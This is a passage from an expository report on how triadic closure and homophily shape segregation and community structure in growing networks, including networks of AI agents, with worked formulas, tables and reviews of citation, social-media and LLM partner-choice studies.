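The minority gains centrality only because closure skips pairs that already have a tie. If closure could also duplicate existing ties, the new ties would follow the pattern of two-step paths, which has the same eigenvectors as the expected network, and the ratio would not change. In a sparse network few pairs already have a tie, so closure does little for a minority's centrality even when it clearly raises integration.

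### A network that keeps growing

The block model shows what happens when one wedge closes in a finished network. To study closure that continues as a network forms, Abebe and colleagues used a 2007 model by the economists Matthew Jackson and Brian Rogers. *Homophily and Long-Run Integration in Social Networks* (Bramoullé, Currarini and colleagues, 2012) had already added node types to that model. Abebe and colleagues added more control over the amount of closure.

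Agents join the network one at a time and never leave. Each newcomer makes its ties in two phases and keeps them all. In the first phase it picks some older agents at random within each type, and in the second it picks others from among those agents' contacts. The model has five quantities:

- *K* is the number of types.
- *N_S* is the number of first contacts that share the newcomer's type.
- *N_D* is the number of first contacts of other types.
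- *N_F* is the number of ties the newcomer makes through introductions.
- α is the share of those introductions that come through first contacts of the newcomer's own type.

A new AI agent might find its first contacts through a registry and the rest through references. The parameter α affects which agent the newcomer asks for an introduction, but the newcomer then picks from that agent's contacts without regard to their types.

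Abebe and colleagues proved that, as the network grows, integration approaches

[*N_D* + (1 − α)*N_F*] / [*N_S* + *N_D* + (*K*/(*K* − 1))(1 − α)*N_F*]

The theorem requires α to be greater than 1/*K* and less than 1. With two types, newcomers must therefore get more than half, but not all, of their introductions through contacts of their own type.

For two types, the formula follows from counting a newcomer's cross-type ties. Let *f* be the integration of the settled network. The newcomer makes *N_D* cross-type ties in the first phase. A contact of its own type introduces it to the other type with probability *f*. A contact of the other type does so with probability 1 − *f*, because most of that agent's own contacts are also of the other type. In a settled network, the newcomer's ties have the same mix as the ties already there, so

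*f*(*N_S* + *N_D* + *N_F*) = *N_D* + α*N_F* *f* + (1 − α)*N_F*(1 − *f*)

Solving for *f* gives the limit above with *K* = 2.

Suppose each newcomer starts with three contacts of its own type and one of the other, so *N_S* = 3 and *N_D* = 1, and asks all four for introductions equally often, so α = 0.75. Integration settles at 0.25 without introductions and at (1 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.33, with four introductions per newcomer. The contact of the other type contributes heavily to this rise because two thirds of its introductions lead to the other type, compared with one third of those from each same-type contact.

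| *N_F* | Integration at α = 0.75 | Integration at α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

Introductions mix the network much less if newcomers seldom ask their contacts of the other type, as in the right-hand column. The workshop paper also covers α = 1, where newcomers ask only contacts of their own type and integration stays at 0.25 however many introductions they receive.

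In this model the absolute and relative effects are both positive exactly when *N_S* is greater than *N_D*/(*K* − 1). For the absolute effect, Abebe and colleagues increased *N_F* and left the first contacts unchanged. For the relative effect, they held the total number of ties and the ratio of *N_S* to *N_D* fixed, so that introductions replaced some of the first contacts. For example, eight ties made up of six same-type and two cross-type first contacts give an integration of 0.25, while three same-type first contacts, one cross-type first contact and four introductions give 0.33.

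In the block model, the relative effect was negative because the alternative to closure was a uniformly random tie. Here the alternative is another first contact, which the newcomer chooses with its usual preference, so the comparison is closer to the one with a homophilous random tie.

The condition on *N_S* treats an even split among types as neutral, which suits groups of equal size. If one group makes up 90% of the population and the other 10%, a majority newcomer choosing four contacts at random would have 3.6 of its own type on average. A newcomer with three mixes more than chance predicts, but the model would still classify it as homophilous.

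More closure also slows the network's approach to its eventual limit. Abebe and colleagues' bound on the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to *t* raised to the power −(*N_S* + *N_D*)/*N*, where *t* is the number of agents that have joined and *N* is the number of ties each one makes. With four first contacts and four introductions, the bound halves each time the network becomes four times as large. With four first contacts and 16 introductions, the network must become 32 times as large to halve the bound. A fast-growing population of agents could therefore remain more divided than its eventual limit for a long time. The formulas use averages and ignore chance fluctuations, but simulated networks reached the predicted values whether they started fully segregated or fully connected.

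Bramoullé and colleagues had found a similar effect for individual members of the network. As an agent gets older, more of its incoming ties come from newcomers who found it through others. If introductions ignore type, the mix of agents linking to it approaches the mix in the population. For equal groups and the same newcomers as above, with four introductions each, their formula puts the average share of an agent's incoming ties from its own type at 75% initially, 71% after eight ties, 62% after 80 and 55% after 800. The newcomers' own choices remain biased, so the network as a whole never becomes fully mixed. When Bramoullé and colleagues let newcomers favour some types of introducer, the imbalance in an agent's incoming ties could still shrink with age, but it generally did not disappear.

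Later simulations support the result for type-blind closure. In the growing network of Bachmann and colleagues, closure reduced segregation when newcomers picked uniformly from their friends of friends, even when they favoured popular nodes and their own group in their other choices. Abebe and colleagues reached the same conclusion after removing the preference for one's own group from introductions in the model of Asikainen and colleagues.

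### A test on scientific citations

Citation networks resemble the growing model in that papers appear in order and never leave, citations are permanent, and researchers find some sources in the reference lists of other papers. Abebe and colleagues tested their formula on more than 1.5 million papers from 2015 to 2020, mostly in computer science and neighbouring fields, with over 4.7 million citations among them. A paper's type was its main field of study. They grouped the major fields into six clusters, each containing fields that cite each other heavily, then fitted the model separately to each cluster and ignored citations between clusters.

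The data do not show how a researcher found a source. If a paper cites both B and C, and B cites C, the researcher may have found C through B or already known about both. Abebe and colleagues considered every way the model allows citations to be assigned to the two phases, and chose the parameters that made the observed citations most likely. They then put those parameters into the formula and compared the predicted integration with the actual integration as it changed from 2015 to 2020.

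Five of the six clusters approached the predicted value. The exception, artificial intelligence, contained more citations than the other five combined. The test is also limited because the parameters came from the same citations as the observed integration. It shows that the model can describe most of the clusters, but not that it describes them better than a model with biased closure would.

Closure had only a small effect in these networks. When Abebe and colleagues removed introductions from the fitted model, they found that closure accounted for 3–5% of integration. Citations between fields therefore came mostly from the first phase.

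In an older test, Bramoullé and colleagues studied 207,912 individual physics papers published between 1985 and 2003. As a paper gathered citations, the share from its own field fell. This fits the prediction that a node's incoming ties become more mixed over time. But they had to assume some bias in the introductions to match the citation patterns, so the data support a weaker form of mixing than the model with type-blind introductions predicts.

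For gender, the evidence favours biased closure more clearly. Bachmann and colleagues fitted four versions of their model to fifty years of collaboration and citation networks in physics and computer science. The best fit in every network and decade was a version in which authors favoured popular colleagues and those of their own gender, both in the network at large and among friends of friends. The researchers inferred these preferences from features of the finished networks, such as segregation and clustering, rather than observing how authors made their choices.

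### Changing newcomers' first ties

An operator can choose the partners on a new agent's starting list more easily than it can control whom the agent meets later. Abebe and colleagues analysed an intervention of this kind, which replaces some same-type first contacts with contacts of other types. It leaves the total number of first contacts unchanged and lasts a short time relative to the network's age. Their human examples were university dormitories and a platform's first recommendations.

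The effects of separate replacements add up, so the immediate effect is proportional to the number of contacts replaced. Each replacement adds one cross-type tie directly, and later newcomers add a few more when they are introduced through it. Earlier replacements have a slightly larger effect because more newcomers arrive after them.

Suppose a network of 10,000 agents has settled at the integration of 0.33 from the example above. The next 100 newcomers start with two contacts of each type instead of three and one. This adds 100 extra cross-type ties to a network of about 80,000 ties, which raises integration by roughly 0.001. Introductions have contributed almost nothing at this stage.

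If newcomers then go back to three and one, the gain fades. The extra cross-type ties continue to produce others through introductions, but their number grows only as the size of the network raised to the power

(*N_F*/*N*) × (*K*α − 1)/(*K* − 1)

This exponent is always less than 1 and equals 0.25 in the example. When the network is 16 times as large, the 100 extra cross-type ties have become about 200, but the total number of ties, which grows in proportion to the network's size, has risen 16-fold. The gain in integration is therefore an eighth of what it was. Without introductions it would be a sixteenth, so closure slows the decline but cannot prevent it.

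If the change is permanent, so that every newcomer starts with two contacts of each type, and α stays at 0.75, integration eventually rises from 0.33 to 0.50. Each newcomer then has on average 1.33 more cross-type ties than newcomers had before the change. One of these comes from replacing a same-type starting contact with a cross-type one, and the remaining 0.33 comes from introductions.

An operator might also want to limit how quickly the network changes, for example to keep it stable. Abebe and colleagues showed that the best policy under such a limit is to make the largest permitted change at every step, because earlier changes have more time to spread.

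*Engineering Social Networks* (Einsiedler, Harmon and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that early contact can shape a network through closure. The researchers studied new students at the Technical University of Denmark who had been randomly assigned to social groups of about seven, and measured later contact from phone calls, text messages and physical meetings. Being in the same group made two students 32 percentage points more likely to form a link, compared with a baseline of 9%. Most of the effects declined after the second semester but persisted.

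Almost all of the increase came from triangles among students in the same group, although the estimated direct effect on pairs was too imprecise to rule out a modest contribution. Einsiedler and colleagues did not measure whether the groups led to more ties between different kinds of students. Their result suggests that the composition of a starting group matters, since closure may mostly link its members to one another. A mixed group would then produce cross-type ties, but a group of similar agents could become a tight cluster.

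## Why the two results differ

Asikainen et al. and Abebe et al. agree about whom agents meet through introductions. Their models differ in whether agents then apply their usual preference for similar agents, and that difference alone can reverse the effect of triadic closure.

In the earlier example of two equal groups, 75% of each agent's contacts share its type, so 62.5% of its friends of friends do too. Out of 1,000 introductions, 625 lead to agents of the same type and 375 to agents of the other type.

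Suppose agents are introduced to the same 1,000 candidates in two cases, 625 of them similar and 375 different. If the agents accept half of each kind, 62.5% of new ties are same-type, compared with 75% of the old ties they replace, and the network mixes. If they instead accept 75% of the similar candidates and 25% of the different ones, they accept 469 similar agents and 94 different ones. About 83% of new ties are then same-type, and segregation grows.

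### Introductions accepted without regard to type

Abebe and colleagues changed only this assumption in Asikainen and colleagues' model to show that it was responsible for the difference. In both versions, agents apply the preference *s* to random candidates. They accept introduced candidates with probability *s*′ if the types match and 1 − *s*′ if they do not. The original model sets *s*′ equal to *s*, while the variant sets it to 1/2.

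With *s*′ at 1/2 and groups of equal size, agents accept half of the candidates they meet in either way. A share *c* of new ties therefore comes from introductions, and the rest from random meetings. Same-type ties make up 2*T*² − 2*T* + 1 of the first kind and *s* of the second, where *T* is again the same-type share of existing ties. The network is at rest when new ties have the same mix as old ones:

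*T* = *c*(2*T*² − 2*T* + 1) + (1 − *c*)*s*

At *s* = 0.75 and *c* = 0.5, *T* settles at about 0.65. It would be 0.75 without closure and 0.82 with the biased rule. The table compares the two rules under the assumption that the groups stay symmetrical.

| Preference *s* | No closure | Unbiased, *c* = 0.5 | Biased, *c* = 0.5 | Unbiased, *c* = 0.75 | Biased, *c* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
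| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

When preference is mild, biased closure adds almost nothing to the sorting, but unbiased closure removes roughly half of it or more.

Theorem 4.1 of Abebe and colleagues states the general result for two types of equal size. Compared with random meetings alone, unbiased closure increases integration if and only if *s* is greater than 1/2 and less than 1. The reason is easier to see if we measure sorting by the imbalance *u* = 2*T* − 1, which is 0 in an evenly mixed network and 1 in a fully separated one. The equation then becomes

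*u* = *cu*² + (1 − *c*)(2*s* − 1)

Random meetings contribute an imbalance of 2*s* − 1, which is the full strength of the preference. Introductions contribute only the square of the existing imbalance, which is smaller because the imbalance is a fraction. Closure therefore moves the network towards an even mix, which means less segregation if agents prefer their own type and less integration if they prefer the other type (*s* below 1/2).

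The theorem leaves out *s* = 1, where agents refuse every stranger of the other type. Even then, unbiased closure can keep the groups connected. Suppose that only one tie in 100 joins the two types, so that about two introductions in 100 cross between them. If introductions supply more than half of new ties (*c* > 1/2), more than one new tie in 100 is cross-type, and the cross-type share grows until *T* reaches 1/(2*c*). At *c* = 0.75, a third of all ties join the two types. At *c* = 0.5 or below, the groups separate completely.

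This rescue requires at least one cross-type tie at the start, because agents with *s* = 1 refuse the random candidates who could provide the first one. When *c* is also 1, a completely separated network stays separated, and any other network ends up evenly mixed. Simulations by Abebe and colleagues closely matched the resting points they had calculated.

### The break-even preference

Real agents may do something in between. The travel company's agent might check the provider's name when it searches a registry but pay less attention to it when a trusted partner recommends someone. Its *s*′ would then be lower than its *s* but above 1/2. Neither paper shows whether closure increases or reduces segregation in this case. The calculation below is original and applies their published equations to two equal groups that stay symmetrical.

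Without closure, *T* equals *s*. Adding closure leaves *T* unchanged if introductions, after agents have accepted or refused them, also produce same-type ties in the proportion *s*. Same-type introductions outnumber cross-type ones by *s*² + (1 − *s*)² to 2*s*(1 − *s*), so the condition is

[*s*² + (1 − *s*)²]*s*′ / [2*s*(1 − *s*)(1 − *s*′)] = *s*/(1 − *s*)

which gives

*s*′ = 2*s*² / [3*s*² + (1 − *s*)²]

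At *s* = 0.75, the break-even value of *s*′ is about 0.64. There are then five same-type introductions for every three cross-type ones. If agents accept their own type 1.8 times as readily as the other, the new ties are same-type by three to one, the same ratio as the existing ties. Closure increases segregation if the preference among introduced candidates is stronger than this, and reduces it if the preference is weaker. With *c* at 0.5, for example, *T* settles at about 0.72 if *s*′ is 0.6 and at about 0.79 if *s*′ is 0.7.

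| Preference among strangers, *s* | As a ratio | Break-even *s*′ | As a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.58 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 to 1 | 0.64 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 0.66 | 2.0 to 1 |

The break-even ratio never exceeds two to one, however strongly agents prefer their own type among strangers. Closure will therefore always increase segregation if agents accept introduced candidates of their own type more than twice as readily as those of another type. The share of introductions, *c*, does not appear in the formula, and it affects how far closure moves the network but not the direction.

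### Evidence from a university

Abebe and colleagues defend unbiased closure partly by defining triadic closure as the effect of a shared contact on whether two people form a tie, regardless of their types. This definition is a sensible way to isolate one cause. But a person who is introduced to someone may respond to the shared contact and the other person's type at once. How the network develops depends on this combined response, which has to be studied empirically.

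Abebe and colleagues also say that evidence from real networks supports their assumption. They cite *Empirical Analysis of an Evolving Social Network* (Kossinets and Watts, 2006), which used email data from a large university to measure how long 1,190 pairs of students took to form a tie once they had a contact in common. Pairs formed ties sooner if they had strong connections to the shared contact, several shared contacts or classes in common. Being the same gender, the same age or in the same year had no significant effect.

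This is weaker support than it seems, because a sample of that size could miss a moderate bias. The analysis also controlled for shared classes. If students of the same age close more wedges because they attend the same classes, the difference counts as an effect of the classes. Closure would still be biased toward students of the same age, even if no one preferred them.

Kossinets and Watts also found that two students connected only through a professor were less likely to form a tie than two connected through another student. In a network with just two types, an effect like this can only make ties less likely between people of the same type, because when two people differ in type, their shared contact always matches one of them. The effect would therefore help to mix the network. But the university had four statuses, and Kossinets and Watts suspected that the effect reflected activities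 they could not observe.

Their later study of the same university, *Origins of Homophily*, used a much larger sample and did find that closure was biased toward similar people. For pairs with a shared contact, each matching attribute multiplied the odds of a tie by 1.26, compared with 2.02 for pairs at least five steps apart. People were therefore less selective about friends of friends than about distant strangers.

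Neither model's assumption fits these figures, so we compare them with the break-even ratio. For a single attribute, a ratio of 2.02 among strangers gives a break-even ratio of 1.61. The observed ratio of 1.26 is lower, which suggests that closure was making the university less segregated than distant meetings alone would have. The margin depends on which strangers we use for comparison. For pairs three steps apart, the factor was 1.34, which gives a break-even ratio of 1.28, too close to 1.26 to tell the two apart.

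The answer changes if several attributes coincide. Suppose two groups differ in age, status and field. The study's model multiplies the odds by the same factor for each match, so the ratio for introduced candidates becomes 1.26³, or about 2.0, which is roughly the break-even value. With four coinciding attributes the ratio is about 2.5, and closure segregates the groups. This estimate is rough because the university was not divided into two equal groups and many of its meetings were far from random. But it suggests that closure can mix groups that differ in one attribute and still separate groups that differ in several. The same could happen among AI agents if those from one provider also shared tools, message formats and roles.

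### Two field experiments on social media

The experiment in *Tendencies toward triadic closure* separated the effect of a shared contact from other reasons for a tie by manipulating the contact. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, the researchers created realistic accounts on X and had them follow ordinary users, some of whom followed back. They then identified thousands of other people who followed one of these users but had no connection to the researchers' accounts.

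Each of these people received a new follower. In one condition, the new follower's profile showed a mutual connection, the user whom the person already followed. In one control condition, the researchers first broke that connection by briefly blocking and unblocking the user, so the profile showed no mutual connection. In other controls, the new follower was an account without the connection.

The researchers assigned mutual connections at random, and having one made people 35% more likely to follow back. A mutual connection can therefore cause a tie on its own. But the 35% is an average, so it does not show whether a mutual connection helped similar and dissimilar strangers equally, which is the comparison that Abebe and colleagues' assumption is about.

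Mosleh, Martel and colleagues measured the preference among strangers in an earlier experiment, *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment* (2021). They created accounts that differed in which American party they supported and how strongly, and used them to follow 842 users. Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account that supported their own party. Neither the user's party nor the strength of the account's partisanship made a significant difference to this preference.

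A ratio of three to one corresponds to *s* = 0.75, for which the break-even ratio is 1.8 to one. The participants were politically active people who had retweeted MSNBC or Fox News, so the preference may be weaker in the wider population. The researchers had planned to follow 6,000 users, but Twitter stopped them after two days.

Together, the two experiments allow a rough estimate of when closure would mix the parties. Users' follow-back rate was about nine percentage points higher for their own party than for the other, which implies rates of roughly 14% and 5%. If a mutual connection raised both rates by 35%, the ratio would stay at about three to one. This is the biased closure that Asikainen and colleagues describe, and it would increase segregation.

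A mutual connection might instead add the same number of percentage points to both rates. An average rise of 35% would then bring them to about 17% for members of the user's own party and 8% for members of the other. That is a ratio of 2.2 to one, which is still above break-even. The ratio would fall to 1.8 only if the connection added about twice as many points to the second rate as to the first.

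A mutual connection might reassure people most when they would otherwise distrust a stranger, but that would need its own evidence, and the calculation combines experiments with different participants. The case for unbiased closure is therefore weak for partisanship. Bachmann and colleagues' fits to collaboration and citation networks also favoured biased closure for gender.

An experiment could settle the matter by giving each participant a follower of the same type or a different type, with or without a mutual connection. The ratio of acceptance rates without the connection would give *s*, and the ratio with it would give *s*′. Researchers could run the same test on AI agents by offering them candidates from different model families, some recommended by a current partner.

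### Separating closure from preference in one snapshot

For most networks, researchers have no experimental data and no record of when ties formed. Peixoto (2021), in *Disentangling homophily, community structure and triadic closure in networks*, developed a method for separating preference from closure using a single snapshot of a network. The two are hard to tell apart because preference produces triangles even without closure, and closure creates dense clusters that look like groups.

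Peixoto's model builds a network in two stages. First, a version of the stochastic block model places "seminal" ties between nodes according to their groups. Closure then adds ties between nodes that share a contact, and these new ties can give other pairs a shared contact, which later rounds can connect. The method works backward from the observed network, searching for groups and a division of the ties into seminal and closure ties that could together have produced it. It also estimates the probability that each tie came from closure.

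Many such divisions are possible, so the method favours those that give the shortest description of the network, counting both the details of the model and the data. It includes an extra group or closure tie only if that makes the description shorter. Peixoto tested this by adding closure ties to a random network of 100 nodes with no groups. The standard block model found five communities, while the new method correctly found a single group.

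The results for real networks varied widely:

| Network | Groups found without closure | Groups found with closure |
|---|---|---|
| Students cooperating on homework | 9 | 1 |
| Friendships at a high school | 26 | 9 |
| Collaborations between network scientists | 27 | 3 |
| American college football games | 11 | 11 |

In the homework network, the method found no evidence that students preferred to work within particular groups. They seemed to pair up with their partners' partners. At the high school, most of the remaining groups corresponded to school grades, but the method attributed one conspicuous cluster of eighth-graders to closure among one student's friends. The football network also contained many triangles, but the method attributed almost none of its ties to closure. Teams play mostly within their own conference, which was enough to produce the triangles.

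Peixoto's method estimates which ties came from triadic closure, and it finds the groups without knowing anyone's type in advance. Its estimates could help narrow the wide range that Asikainen and colleagues gave for the preference of political bloggers.

Peixoto's model cannot show whether closure is biased because it assumes, like the model of Abebe and colleagues, that the types of a wedge's two ends don't affect whether it closes. The probability of closure depends on the node in the middle and is the same for every unlinked pair of that node's contacts. If same-type wedges close more often, the method may attribute some of the extra ties to preference in the first stage. Its estimates of closure would then be too low, and combining them with Asikainen and colleagues' model of biased closure would be inconsistent.

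A modified version of the model could let the probability of closure also depend on whether the two people it would connect belong to the same group. If this version gave a shorter description of the network, even after counting the extra parameter, that would be evidence of biased closure. The evidence would still depend on the model's assumptions about how the first ties formed, because a snapshot does not record the introductions that people refused.

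## Tight groups that form from shared contacts alone

Triadic closure can mix agents of different types while gathering them into dense groups. Closing a wedge always creates at least one triangle, and it also raises integration if the two newly linked agents differ in type.

Triadic closure can therefore counteract sorting by type if agents show little or no preference among the candidates they meet through introductions. But it also produces dense groups whose members mostly know one another, even among agents that have no types.

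### A growing network of identical agents

Bianconi, Darst and colleagues (2014), in *Triadic closure as a basic generating mechanism of communities in complex networks*, simulated a network that agents join one at a time. Each newcomer makes the same number of ties, by two rules:

1. Its first tie goes to a random agent.
2. Each further tie goes, with a fixed probability, to a random contact of that first agent. Otherwise it goes to a random member of the network.

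Groups form because chance gives some parts of the young network more ties than others. If a newcomer's first contact is in a dense part, most of that contact's own ties are there too, so the newcomer's other ties make that part denser. As a group grows, some parts of it become denser than others. New ties then concentrate in the densest parts, and the group splits into smaller groups, which grow and split in the same way.

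To measure this, Bianconi and colleagues took the number of contacts a node has in its own group, subtracted the most it has in any other group, and divided the result by its total number of contacts. A node with four contacts in its own group and one in another scores (4 − 1)/5, or 0.6. The average score is 1 for a set of separate cliques and about 0 for a random network. When each new node made two ties and always formed the second through closure, the average rose steadily, with a sudden drop each time a group split, whereas it stayed low without closure.

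Tight groups can also form in a network that isn't growing. Bianconi and colleagues found similar groups in an older model with a fixed number of nodes, where ties keep forming and lapsing.

These groups need not match any type of agent. Suppose we randomly label half the agents in the finished network as running on one provider's model and the rest as running on another's. About half of all ties will then be between agents of different types, however tight the groups are. Membership is also accidental, since running the process again would probably put the nodes in completely different groups, as Peixoto notes of a similar example.

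### When groups fail to appear

In the simulations of Bianconi and colleagues, groups were most pronounced when closure was frequent and each newcomer made few ties. Having more ties made at random weakened the groups. When newcomers made many ties and rarely used closure, the search for groups found only one, which included the whole network.

Very unequal popularity also prevented separate groups from forming. In a variant of the model, some nodes were inherently more attractive than others. When the differences were large enough, a few "superhubs" had a large share of all ties, and most other nodes were linked to two or more of them. The superhubs were also linked to each other, so the clustering coefficient was very high, even though the nodes around them had few ties among themselves. A population of AI agents that all relied on the same few popular agents could likewise have many triangles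 but no closed groups.

In *Emergence of network communities driven by local rules*, Vazquez (2025) asked how large a network must be before groups are almost certain to form. One of his rules links each newcomer to a random node and one of that node's contacts, which is the model above with two ties and constant closure. He grew 1,000 networks of each size and searched for groups using two methods that find none in random networks. The probability of finding at least two groups reached 95% at 81 nodes with one method and at 222 with the other.

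He then rewired the ties at random while keeping each node's number of contacts the same. The groups disappeared, so differences in the number of contacts could not explain them. Another of his rules also produced groups, even though it creates no triangles. Under all the rules that produced groups, new ties stay within a small neighbourhood.

*Local network growth* (Vazquez, 2026) describes a model in which each newcomer links to two existing nodes, and whether groups are almost certain to form depends on how close those two nodes must be. If they must already be linked, groups are almost certain once the network has 108 nodes. If they can be two steps apart, the threshold rises to 1,090. If they can be three steps apart, groups are not certain at any size. Agents that used a registry to find some partners far from their existing contacts would therefore be less likely to form such groups.

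A search for groups can also find them in a network where every node has an identical position. Vazquez considers a ring in which each node is tied to the two nearest nodes on each side. Once the ring has about 34 nodes, a standard statistical model describes it better as two groups than as one, though the boundaries between the groups could be anywhere.

The most common method, which looks for the division with the highest modularity, is even less reliable. Vazquez found that it reported groups in every kind of network he tested with ten or more nodes, including the rewired ones. A modularity score for a network of AI agents therefore needs to be compared with the score for a rewired version of the same network.

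Researchers disagree about whether groups produced by closure are real communities. Peixoto calls them apparent communities because they do not reflect any affinity between their members. When he generated networks of 10,000 nodes with ten built-in groups and added closure, the standard method could report far more than ten groups. Vazquez treats such groups as a genuine product of the way networks grow. The two are asking different questions, and Peixoto's matters for judging whether agents prefer certain partners. It does not matter for judging where messages travel, because a dense group has the same effect whatever caused it.

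### Ties that strengthen with use

So far every tie has counted equally, but an agent may return more often to partners that have been useful. In *Emergence of communities in weighted networks*, Kumpula, Onnela and colleagues (2007) gave each tie a strength that grows with use. An agent searches by moving to one of its contacts, then to one of that contact's contacts, and is more likely to follow stronger ties. It may form a tie if the search ends at a stranger, and if the search ends at an existing contact, their tie grows stronger. Either way, the ties followed during the search also grow stronger. Agents occasionally link to a random member of the network, and in each round newcomers with no ties replace a few agents.

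Kumpula and colleagues varied how much strength a tie gained from each use, in networks of 50,000 nodes with about ten ties each. When use added no strength, closure still operated, but the networks had no apparent community structure, and a search for overlapping cliques found groups averaging about six members. When each use added at least a fifth of a new tie's strength, the groups averaged about 20 members, and the largest had several hundred.

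This happened because each agent searched through its strongest ties, usually reached someone it already knew, and strengthened the same ties again. The travel company's agent could repeat this pattern, even with no preference for its own model family, if it kept asking for referrals from the partners that had helped it most often.

No groups appeared when ties gained no strength, which seems to conflict with the finding that closure alone can produce them. One possible reason is that these networks had about ten ties per node, whereas Bianconi and colleagues found the clearest groups in sparser networks. The two studies also used different methods to detect groups.

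### Choosing among friends of friends

How an agent picks from its friends of friends can determine whether closure mixes types, even if the agent ignores type. The following original calculation uses a block model with 25 agents of each type, *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.1, a network that researchers have also used to test how language models choose partners.

Two agents of the same type have 48 possible shared contacts, 23 of their own type and 25 of the other. On average, they share 23 × 0.5² + 25 × 0.1² = 6.0 of them. Two agents of different types share an average of 48 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.4 contacts. Among existing ties, 17% are cross-type. The table shows how often the next tie would be cross-type under each of six rules.

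| Rule for choosing an unlinked pair or candidate | Next tie is cross-type |
|---|---|
| Any unlinked pair, at random | 65% |
| Any pair with at least one shared contact, at random | 63% |
| In proportion to shared contacts (a random wedge) | 43% |
| In proportion to shared contacts squared | 27% |
| In proportion to shared contacts cubed | 17% |
| Each agent picks the candidate with the most shared contacts | about 1% |

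Closing a random wedge mixes the two types in this network, whereas always picking the candidate with the most shared contacts divides them further. A typical agent has about 12 unlinked candidates of its own type and 22 or 23 of the other. But the top candidate of its own type shares about nine contacts with it, while the top candidate of the other type shares only about five. In this network, the number of shared contacts indicates an agent's type almost as well as a label would.

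Ranking candidates by shared contacts is therefore a form of biased closure that needs no preference for similar agents. An agent might show no preference in a test that offered it two strangers of different types, yet still stay within its own block whenever it ranked candidates this way. Ranking has this effect only if the network is already divided. If *p* and *q* were equal, pairs within a block and pairs across blocks would share the same number of contacts on average, and ranking would favour neither.

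The table describes only the next tie. An agent that kept all its ties would run out of unlinked candidates of its own type after about 12 choices and would then have to choose the other type. An agent that dropped an old tie for each new one would keep freeing up candidates of its own type, so the division could last.

*Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026) simulates the repeated process. Each agent has an opinion that its contacts influence, rather than a fixed type. In each round an agent accepts a recommended contact and drops an existing one at random. The algorithm weights candidates by their number of shared contacts raised to an adjustable power, with a little noise. When recommendations depended mainly on shared contacts, the population stayed in consensus until the power was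 above 1. This fits the calculation, in which weighting candidates in proportion to shared contacts mixes the types, and only much steeper weighting stops the mixing.

Closure in real networks seems selective. In *Predicting triadic closure in networks using communicability distance functions*, Estrada and Arrigo (2014) studied 25 networks. Their method, based on how easily nodes can communicate, correctly predicted 20% of closures, compared with 7.6% for random guessing. But these figures don't measure how strongly people favour candidates with many shared contacts.

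*Social Networks* (2025) reports that in email data from the energy company Enron, pairs with more shared contacts were more likely to be linked. This does not settle the matter either, because random wedge closing would have the same effect. A pair with six shared contacts forms six wedges, so it has six chances to become linked.

Ranking can also work differently in networks with very popular members. *Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) simulated five recommendation algorithms on networks of 1,000 nodes in which ties have a direction, as when one account follows another. Each algorithm ignored type and recommended only its top candidate. All five raised clustering, but they affected the two groups differently.

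Two algorithms that used shared contacts had different effects when both groups strongly preferred their own type and the minority made up 30% of nodes. One ranked candidates by how many of a user's contacts followed them. It favoured popular accounts and steered ties towards the majority, including ties from the minority. The other ranked candidates by how many accounts they and the user both followed, and it increased the share of ties within the minority. An operator would therefore need to know whether a referral system uses shared contacts and which ones it counts.

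### Benefits and costs of dense groups

Dense groups make it easier to check information, because an agent whose partners also talk to each other can ask one of them about another's answer or past work. They also make it easier for agents to copy each other, which makes their agreement less informative. Suppose each of three agents is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of the three will be wrong only about 10% of the time. If all three repeat the same source, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single agent.

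Shared contacts can also make strangers more acceptable, as in the field experiment on X. The experiment is only indirect evidence of trust, since following an account takes little effort.

The main drawback is redundancy, which Rapoport used to explain why information spreads slowly. Suppose an agent has ten contacts, each of whom also has ten. If none of these contacts overlap, the agent can reach 90 others in two steps. If the agent and its contacts form a fully linked group of 11, it can reach no one else. If every member of such groups had one extra tie, each to a different group, the agent could reach about 20 others in two steps.

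Dense groups can lose ties and stay connected. In a fully linked group of 11, two members who lose their tie can still reach each other through any of the nine others. Connections between groups are more fragile. Kumpula and colleagues removed ties from their simulated networks in order of strength, once starting with the weakest and once with the strongest. In networks where use strengthened ties enough, removing the weakest first caused an earlier breakup, because weak ties connected the groups. Granovetter had described the same pattern among people. An AI agent that dropped its least-used partners to save money could therefore cut the ties that connect its group to the rest of the population.

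## Whether language-model agents pick similar partners and friends of friends

The argument that AI agents will fragment into closed groups depends on them favouring their own type and finding new partners through existing ones. In experiments, language models often picked similar partners as friends, but often did not when choosing someone useful.

### Friends with a hobby in common

Papachristou and Yuan (2025) published an early set of such tests in *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*, first posted in 2024. They used models that newer ones have since replaced, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

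In one test, 50 agents each had a hobby, a favourite colour and a home location, with three options for each. Every agent saw the others' profiles and could pick up to five people "to be friends with". With every model tested, agents picked others who shared their hobby, colour or location more often than chance would produce, and this held for each attribute in school, workplace and community settings. A shared colour mattered about as much as a shared hobby. When the profiles also included a lucky number from 0 to 9, agents sorted by it much less, but still more than by chance.

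The test shows that these models choose similar partners when profiles give them no other basis for choosing, but it didn't measure how much they would give up for a similar partner.

### Shared contacts as the only cue

Papachristou and Yuan tested triadic closure by starting with the block model used above to compare rules for choosing among friends of friends. It has two groups of 25 agents, with *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.1. Each agent in turn saw the agents it had no tie to and the contacts it shared with each, then chose new friends from those agents. All the language models favoured candidates with more shared contacts, and the share of two-step paths that belonged to triangles rose in every setting.

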